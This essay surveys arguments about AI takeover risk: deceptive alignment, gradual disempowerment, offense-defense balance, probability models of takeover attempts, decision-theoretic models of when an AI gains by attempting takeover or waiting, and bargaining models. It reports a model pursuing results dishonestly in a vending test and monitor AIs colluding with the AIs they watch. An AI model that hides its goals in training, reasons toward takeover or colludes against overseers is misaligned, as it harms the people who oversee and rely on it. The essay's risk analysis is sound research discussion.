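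Barak suggested dividing the work among separate AIs. One would propose a feature with a measurable benefit, another would write the code, and a third would earn its reward by finding bugs in it. Christiano agreed that people would probably build systems like this and was fairly optimistic about them. But the AI testing the code might also lie if that raised its score, and he thought nobody yet knew how such contests would turn out when the AIs had expertise their human judges lacked.

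Christiano's other mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training for the sake of a different goal:

1. During training, the system happens to acquire some long-term goal.
2. It becomes capable enough to understand that training will change it if it performs badly.
3. A changed system might not pursue the goal, so the system performs as well as it can.
4. Training responds only to performance, so it leaves the goal in place. A very wide range of long-term goals can lead to good performance in this way, whereas few short-term goals can.
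5. When the system later gets a chance to pursue its goal without correction, it may take it.

A behavioural test cannot easily expose such a system, because it will do whatever it takes to pass. Christiano added that all of this could happen even if the AI were worse than people at reasoning about the long term.

Edelman found the mechanism speculative but plausible. He expected that a system with a suitable short-term goal would usually do better in training, because it could learn from many examples how to perform well, while a deceptive one would have to work out why good performance served its goal. More importantly, he replied that Hypothesis 2 requires deception to arise nearly every time, not just often. Christiano agreed that occasional deception would be much better, and more likely if developers worked at it. But developers might still be unable to tell deceptive systems from honest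 ones, and choosing whichever system seemed to work best could favour the deceptive ones.

Edelman's reply shows that deceptive alignment may not establish Hypothesis 2, but a catastrophe could happen even if that hypothesis has exceptions. Christiano asks what would happen in a conflict between AIs with harmful goals and everyone else. A majority of honest AIs would be less useful in that conflict if nobody knew which ones they were.

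In November 2022, Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of significant trouble from the tampering mechanism if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He gave a 25% chance that deceptive alignment would become a serious problem that arrived soon enough to matter and had no simple fix. Neither figure is a probability of takeover, because people might solve the problem in time. He put the overall risk at 10–20%, depending on what one counts. Barak declined to give probabilities and doubted that anyone could meaningfully distinguish 75% from 90% for such events. Christiano's numbers are one researcher's guesses from four years ago, but he considered the danger large even though he shared much of the scepticism about superhuman strategy.

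### Losing control without a planner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI has to seek power or scheme against anyone. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot ignore the population completely, and its soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did this work, governments could do without most people's cooperation. The paper cites countries that live off oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens.

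Competition could bring this about without anyone intending it. Suppose companies whose managers approve every decision grow by 5% a year, while rivals that leave decisions to AI grow by 8%. If the two groups start out the same size, the first group will have only about a fifth of the market after 50 years. No one needs to forecast anything beyond next year's profits for this to happen.

A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the product of many agents, and lists the competence of the AI involved as "variable". So this route might not require a strong planner, let alone a superhuman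 one.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of this story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in power. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax them; otherwise, the income goes to the people who own capital. According to the essay, it is also hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control, since few people would have to reach an agreement and honest AI advisers could warn them. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

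Ownership may be weaker protection than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. If a handful of owners did keep control, the result could still be a catastrophe for everyone else, though it would not be an AI takeover.

The critical essay's other main objection is that people can deal with gradual harms as they appear, using much better knowledge and AI tools than they have today. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate these objections, arguing that a country that restricts AI alone may fall behind the ones that don't.

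Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios every feedback makes matters worse. In these scenarios, people lose influence step by step without organising serious opposition, although technological change has provoked resistance and reversals in the past. The objection resembles the chaos argument. Extending present trends over decades of social change is long-range forecasting, and anyone who accepts the chaos argument should distrust it as much as an AI's twenty-year plan. This weakens confident predictions of gradual disempowerment, but such disempowerment could still happen. Jedlička does not find unpredictability reassuring either, because he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major conflict.

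### The same limits on defenders

Chaos gives humans no advantage over AI. If an AI cannot foresee how a ten-year scheme will turn out, a regulator cannot foresee the effects of handing decisions to AI for ten years either. Christiano's tampering mechanism and gradual disempowerment both involve harms that come to light long after the decisions that caused them. By then, defenders may be unable to correct the harms, as in the control problems where a delayed measurement lets the error grow.

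Defenders start in a stronger position. People own the data centres, make the laws and command the armies. They only need to preserve this arrangement, whereas an AI would have to change it. They also don't need to understand the plan behind a slow attempt to gain power in order to resist it, provided they notice its effects and push back. Barak and Edelman therefore want more work on prevention and deterrence, such as using AI to prove mathematically that important software is secure.

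Christiano thought it particularly plausible that computer security defenders could win even against a much more capable attacker, though he said this was not yet true in 2022. He worried more about targets that are harder to protect. Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who disputed Barak and Edelman's use of chaos theory, gave two examples. A proof that software is secure fails if the attacker finds a hardware flaw that the proof did not consider, and it is unclear how anyone could verify that protections against a biological attack are foolproof.

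*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that a defender must secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to find only one. It also suggests an AI that expects its developer to replace it might act while still weaker than humanity, because a small chance of success would be better for it than none. Defenders would then face an easier opponent but have less time to prepare. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is pessimistic about relying on well-behaved AIs for protection, because people may not trust these AIs enough to let them act, and the AIs may lack the resources to stop a dangerous system.

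The defenders' starting position could also weaken. In Karnofsky's scenario and in gradual disempowerment, people hand work and authority to AI because it is profitable, and each transfer leaves them less able to defend themselves. Christiano adds that if AI becomes superhuman at short tasks, people will need other AIs to watch it. If those AIs have the same flaws, they might side with the AI they are supposed to watch.

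### Which abilities AI has now

Whether ordinary planning plus other advantages would be enough depends partly on how many AIs there are and how fast they work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" whose developer could run millions of copies on the computers used to train it, each working roughly 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this number of copies matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Karnofsky's figure was several times higher, but for 2036. Amodei's numbers are projections, and he cautions that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for an AI to use its full speed.

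AI already has that speed for some kinds of work. The superforecaster de Neufville estimates that AI systems can do a week of his research in half an hour, which would make them about 80 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. AI's technical skill has also advanced a long way. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI solved one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics in 2026. AI holds positions of trust less often, but a few business owners have begun to let it spend money, deal with suppliers and manage staff.

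The weakest part of the premise is currently its assumption that AI agents can do ordinary planning. In the business tests of 2026, agents often did worse than a simple set of rules or a competent person. An agent that cannot keep a café stocked with bread is unlikely to conceal a build-up of servers and weapons for years. But these failures come from poor memory and inconsistent effort, and developers can improve both without overcoming any limit set by chaos. Scores on the simpler tests are already rising.

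Gradual disempowerment requires less of AI, because people only have to find it worth using. Christiano's tampering mechanism requires AI to pursue good results dishonestly, which some models already do. Claude Opus 5 did so in its vending test. This is evidence for the mechanism's early steps, in which rewarding results also rewards deception, but not for its later steps, in which an AI learns to hide its deception for months or years.

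## The second conclusion: no takeover plan is reliable

The chaos argument also suggests that no takeover plan would be reliable, however clever the planner, because nobody can foresee how people will react to each step. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a strong version of this argument. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would take over and wipe out humanity. The reviewer thinks that wars, elections and living organisms are too complex for any mind to understand or control fully. Past a certain point a planner has to experiment, which is slow, and the results regularly surprise even very clever people.

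Opponents make the planner's task harder. An AI attempting a takeover would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would want to keep their power and could ask other AI systems for advice. If the AI tested its methods on real people first, it would risk being discovered.

The reviewer also sees a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, could have predicted from the rules of natural selection that peacocks would grow such large tails. Yet they guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new organisms in less than a week. The two claims are compatible, because designing an organism doesn't require predicting what evolution would produce. But the AI would still have to test its designs, and that could take much longer than a week.

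### Ten steps in a row

Suppose that a takeover requires ten steps, such as copying the AI onto other computers, earning money and gaining control of factories. Each step has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all ten work is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If every step of a plan must succeed, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, a ten-step plan works about 35% of the time and a 30-step plan about 4%.

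Suppose the planner can retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so the chance that the plan works rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. This improvement comes entirely from the planner's ability to notice and correct failures, not from better foresight.

Whether the AI can retry depends on the step. If it writes a program that doesn't work, it can fix the program without anyone knowing. If it tries to bribe a general, the general may report it, and human coups often fail this way. Suppose half of all failures expose the plan and end it. Each step then works 94.5% of the time, and the whole plan works 57% of the time. Steps that depend on people's reactions are the hardest to predict and often the hardest to retry, which is a good reason to doubt plans with many of them.

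However, the steps may not be independent. If all ten steps work whenever the AI's overseers notice nothing, and the overseers notice nothing 90% of the time, the plan works 90% of the time without any retries. Early success can also make later steps easier, for example by bringing in money. Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps and giving each a 90% chance, without estimating how likely each step is once the earlier ones have worked.

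### Twenty attempts

An unreliable plan can still be a serious danger if enough AIs try it. Suppose there are 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The attempts might come from different companies' AIs, or from successive models over many years. Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption about the 20 attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
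|---|---|
| They are independent, at 5% each | 64% |
| There is a 50% chance that human defences stop every attempt; otherwise each has a 10% chance | 44% |
| All succeed or fail together | 5% |
| Each failure reduces the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 36% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 10% |
| Each failure increases the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 96% |

Shared causes reduce the total because the 20 attempts are no longer independent. If all 20 came from copies of one model, they might amount to little more than one attempt.

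Human learning reduces the total further. After a serious failed attempt, people could withdraw the model, secure the systems it attacked and watch other models more closely. But they can learn only from failures they recognise. They may learn little from an attempt that looks like an ordinary computer break-in, while the AI, or a later one that reads about it, learns what to avoid. The last row of the table shows what could happen if AIs learned from failure faster than people did.

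### Whether an AI would try

An AI that expected to fail might not attempt a takeover at all. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice for an AI with no objection to harming people. The AI earns a reward r at each step while it is running, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. If it cooperates indefinitely, its expected reward is

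r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes over, it pays a one-off cost C, loses one step's reward and then runs for ever without any risk of shutdown. That is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

If γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, cooperating is worth about 50r and takeover is worth 99r − C. The AI would therefore choose takeover unless C is more than about 49r.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is exactly what the second conclusion denies. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that after a failure people shut the AI down, leaving it with nothing. If takeover has no other cost, the AI should gamble only when q is above these levels:

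| Risk of shutdown per step | Patient AI (γ = 0.99) | Less patient AI (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | Never worthwhile |
| 1% | 51% | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | 9% | 58% |
| 50% | 2% | 20% |

An AI that expects a long future under human control should therefore reject a poor gamble, but one that expects its developer to replace it soon has much less to lose.

The AI could also wait. In Saklakov's model it has no reason to delay an attempt, because its prospects never change. But if an AI's chance of success is growing, even a small improvement can make waiting worthwhile. A patient AI with a 1% shutdown risk and a 60% chance of success should wait another step if its chance will then be above 60.2%. With a 50% shutdown risk, it should act immediately, because no improvement could outweigh the risk. Rapid progress in AI gives a system a reason to wait only if it expects to benefit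 from that progress, and a model gains nothing from a more powerful successor with different goals.

The table also assumes that the AI earns the same reward per step after a takeover as before. If it wants as many resources as possible, controlling the world could be worth far more to it. If the reward were 100 times as large after a takeover, the 51% in the table would fall to about 0.5%. *AI welfare as a demotivator for takeover* illustrates the problem with a choice made on behalf of humanity. People can keep the Solar System and a dozen other stars for certain, or gamble on either owning the whole universe or going extinct. If the universe has 10²² stars, someone who only wanted to maximise the expected number of stars would gamble even with a chance of success of about one in 10²¹, but the essay rejects the gamble at those odds.

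Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose it values resources by their square root, and a successful takeover would give it everything. With a 5% chance of success, it would accept a guaranteed 0.25% of the world's resources instead of trying, whereas an AI that cared only about the average amount it would get would want 5%. With a 50% chance, the first AI would accept 25% and the second would want 50%. *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that an AI might not believe people would hand over half the universe, so a promise that large could fail even if they meant it.

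Some evidence suggests that this kind of caution can carry over from small stakes to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Researchers trained it to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then offered it a safe option called "Cooperate" when the stakes were astronomically high. It chose that option 2.45% of the time before training and between 46% and 67% of the time afterwards, depending on the method. This is a large change but far from a guarantee, and a model's answers about imaginary gambles are weak evidence of how a more capable model would act.

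Paying AIs not to rebel could also leave people with less convincing evidence of danger. A commenter on *Risk averse AIs* argues that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than an AI that accepted a deal and then helped show in a laboratory that it was misaligned. They accept that people might dismiss even strong evidence.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) compares war to a lottery that both sides pay to enter. If an AI and humanity each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the world's resources, each side can expect 40% of the original resources (0.5 × 0.8) from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any agreement that gave the AI between 40% and 60% and humanity the rest.

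But if each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects to get 64% from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein, a philosopher, thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war of this kind, and the two sides may reason very differently. So unpredictability could make war more likely, and it discourages an attack only if the attacker knows its chances are poor.

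Goldstein's other main worry is that the balance of power will change. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning now but will have a 70% chance later. Humanity can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, by fighting now. Later, the AI would reject any deal that gave it less than 56%, so humanity could get at most 44%. Humans may therefore prefer to fight early, and an AI that expects this may attack first. The AI could promise to share more later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Saklakov similarly finds no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because people who knew this would try to shut it down first. That would raise the shutdown risk in the table, so the AI would accept worse odds.

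Other work gives more reason for hope. In the model from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), even a greedy AI that is stronger than humanity cooperates if people can credibly punish it. The worst outcome requires three conditions at once, including that people can't credibly punish the AI. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI with a realistic path to independence in space would have less reason to start an early war on Earth, though the two sides might not trust each other to keep the peace.

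Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expects human threats to become less effective as AI grows more capable, because the damage people can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. People may then accept a peaceful bargain that leaves them worse off than before AI existed, because fighting would be even worse. In that case, the unreliability of takeover plans wouldn't protect them, because the AI wouldn't need to attempt one.

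### Destruction and control

Unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to producing one precise outcome than to breaking something. Suppose an industry depends on 20 suppliers and can't operate without any one of them. A planner with an independent 90% chance of gaining control of each supplier has only a 12% chance of controlling all 20. A saboteur with an independent 10% chance of stopping each supplier has an 88% chance of halting the industry, and doesn't need to know which supplier will fail. If every supplier has an equally secure replacement that the saboteur must also stop, the chance of halting the industry falls to 18%.

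Killing everyone is more like controlling all 20 suppliers than stopping one, because the attack has to succeed everywhere, against people who hide and adapt. It would also harm an AI that still needed human workers. In Mohseni's model, θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. Suppose people need 30% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and this share is also enough to keep them working. If the AI trades with them, it gets the full value of the other 70%. Without people, it has all the resources but gets only a fraction θ of their full value. The AI therefore does better by trading if θ is 0.2, and better alone if θ is 0.9. Its intelligence affects these results only insofar as it helps the AI do without people.

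Most AIs would therefore have little reason to pursue even the easiest destruction as an end in itself. But an AI might threaten destruction to get its way, or cause it during a failed takeover attempt. Such an attempt could kill millions of people, so the chance of a catastrophe is higher than the chance of a successful takeover.

### Keeping control

By definition, a takeover gives AI systems lasting control, so winning the first conflict isn't enough. If an AI has a 1% chance of losing power each year, it has a 61% chance of keeping it for 50 years but less than one chance in 20,000 of keeping it for 1,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, it would need to reduce the annual risk to about 0.01%.

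It might be able to do that. A ruler doesn't have to foresee a rebellion ten years ahead if it can detect and stop one within days, and an AI that controlled the world's communications and weapons would be well placed to do so. Human dictators also grow old and have to trust their successors, whereas an AI can copy itself. But its copies could become a threat. Mohseni shows that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, an AI population stays aligned with humans only while something reliably punishes misaligned variants. An AI ruler might have the same difficulty keeping its copies loyal.

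The AI's control would probably be most fragile in the first few months, when it might still depend on people to run power stations and repair machines. After that, unpredictability would also hinder human rebels, who would have to plan against an opponent that was watching them. The AI could also do permanent harm even if it held control only briefly.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

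Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody can foresee how such a conflict would unfold, but they think the winner is much easier to predict. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they call predicting the AI's strategy a "hard call" and predicting the winner an "easy call", as in a game against the chess engine Stockfish. They think even an AI no cleverer than a moderately gifted human genius would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they call human extinction by far the most likely result of rushing to build such AI, but say they didn't intend the book's title to express complete certainty.

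This is a good reply to the argument that an AI can't be sure of winning because nobody can predict each move. But people know how strong Stockfish is because engines have beaten humans in many games, and there is no such record for a war between AI and humanity.

The Understanding AI reviewer adds that chess has simple rules, a board both players can see in full, and equal starting forces. A human who can consult another copy of the engine has an even chance against it. A large enough material disadvantage matters even in chess, since no engine could beat the world champion with only a king and two pawns against a full set of pieces. How easy it is to predict the outcome of a takeover attempt therefore depends on both how much stronger the AI is and how much it has to overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably be right about an AI that could outthink and outproduce everyone else combined,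 and chaos would be little help to humanity. The outcome would be much harder to predict for the first AI capable of trying.

### How much power intelligence brings

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, doubts that intelligence alone brings as much power as such predictions assume. She compares a Stone Age genius who spends all day fetching water with a person of average intelligence in modern America, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person is more powerful because millions of other people have built up knowledge, tools and cooperation. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might therefore do impressive work without having better technology than everyone else. The Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people for several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his brilliance, worked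 on it.

Grace adds that money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and that people can withhold them from AI. Evidence from humans suggests that intelligence doesn't easily overcome such disadvantages. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Like the Swedish test scores, these estimates compare people with each other, so they are a poor guide to the effects of much larger differences in intelligence.

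Grace also questions whether takeover would be worthwhile for many goals. She wants romance in her life, and ruling the universe might help with that, but it would take far more effort than other ways of finding it. An AI might find takeover easier than she would, but it would have to be vastly easier to become the best way to achieve most goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses a similar objection, that extreme power is generally no more useful than a moderate amount, but considers it doubtful for open-ended goals, which an AI can always pursue further with more resources. Her point is therefore strongest for AIs with modest or short-term goals.

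Grace's arguments apply better to one very clever system than to a large population of AIs. She says that AIs with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. Since she wrote, business owners have begun to give AI money and authority, and companies may soon be able to run millions of copies. This weakens the objection that AI would lack access to society's resources, though people could still restrict that access. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

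### How both conclusions can hold

It is possible both that no takeover plan is reliable and that an AI could cause a catastrophe without superhuman planning. Suppose an attempt by an AI with ordinary planning ability has a 5% chance of success, and that superhuman planning would double this to 10%. Every plan is then unreliable, but the overall risk depends on how many attempts there are and how people respond:

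| Circumstances | Ordinary planning | Superhuman planning |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, with each failure halving the next one's chance | 9% | 17% |
| 50 independent attempts, with no learning on either side | 92% | 99% |

If AIs make only three attempts, the unreliability of their plans provides real protection, though planning skill still almost doubles the risk. One would expect roughly this few attempts if few AIs wanted to take over, if they had good prospects under human control, and if people noticed failures and learned from them.

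With 50 attempts, ordinary planners are very likely to succeed at least once, even though each plan will probably fail. Superhuman planning doubles each attempt's chance of success but hardly changes the chance that at least one succeeds. The conclusion that catastrophe needs no superhuman planner is then more important than the conclusion that no takeover plan is reliable. It would also matter more if people lost control gradually, since that wouldn't require any AI to attempt a takeover.

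Both conclusions would be wrong about an AI that needed superhuman planning to win but could win reliably with it. For such an AI to exist, planning far better than humans can would have to be possible, and the AI would need enough power to recover when people did something it hadn't foreseen.
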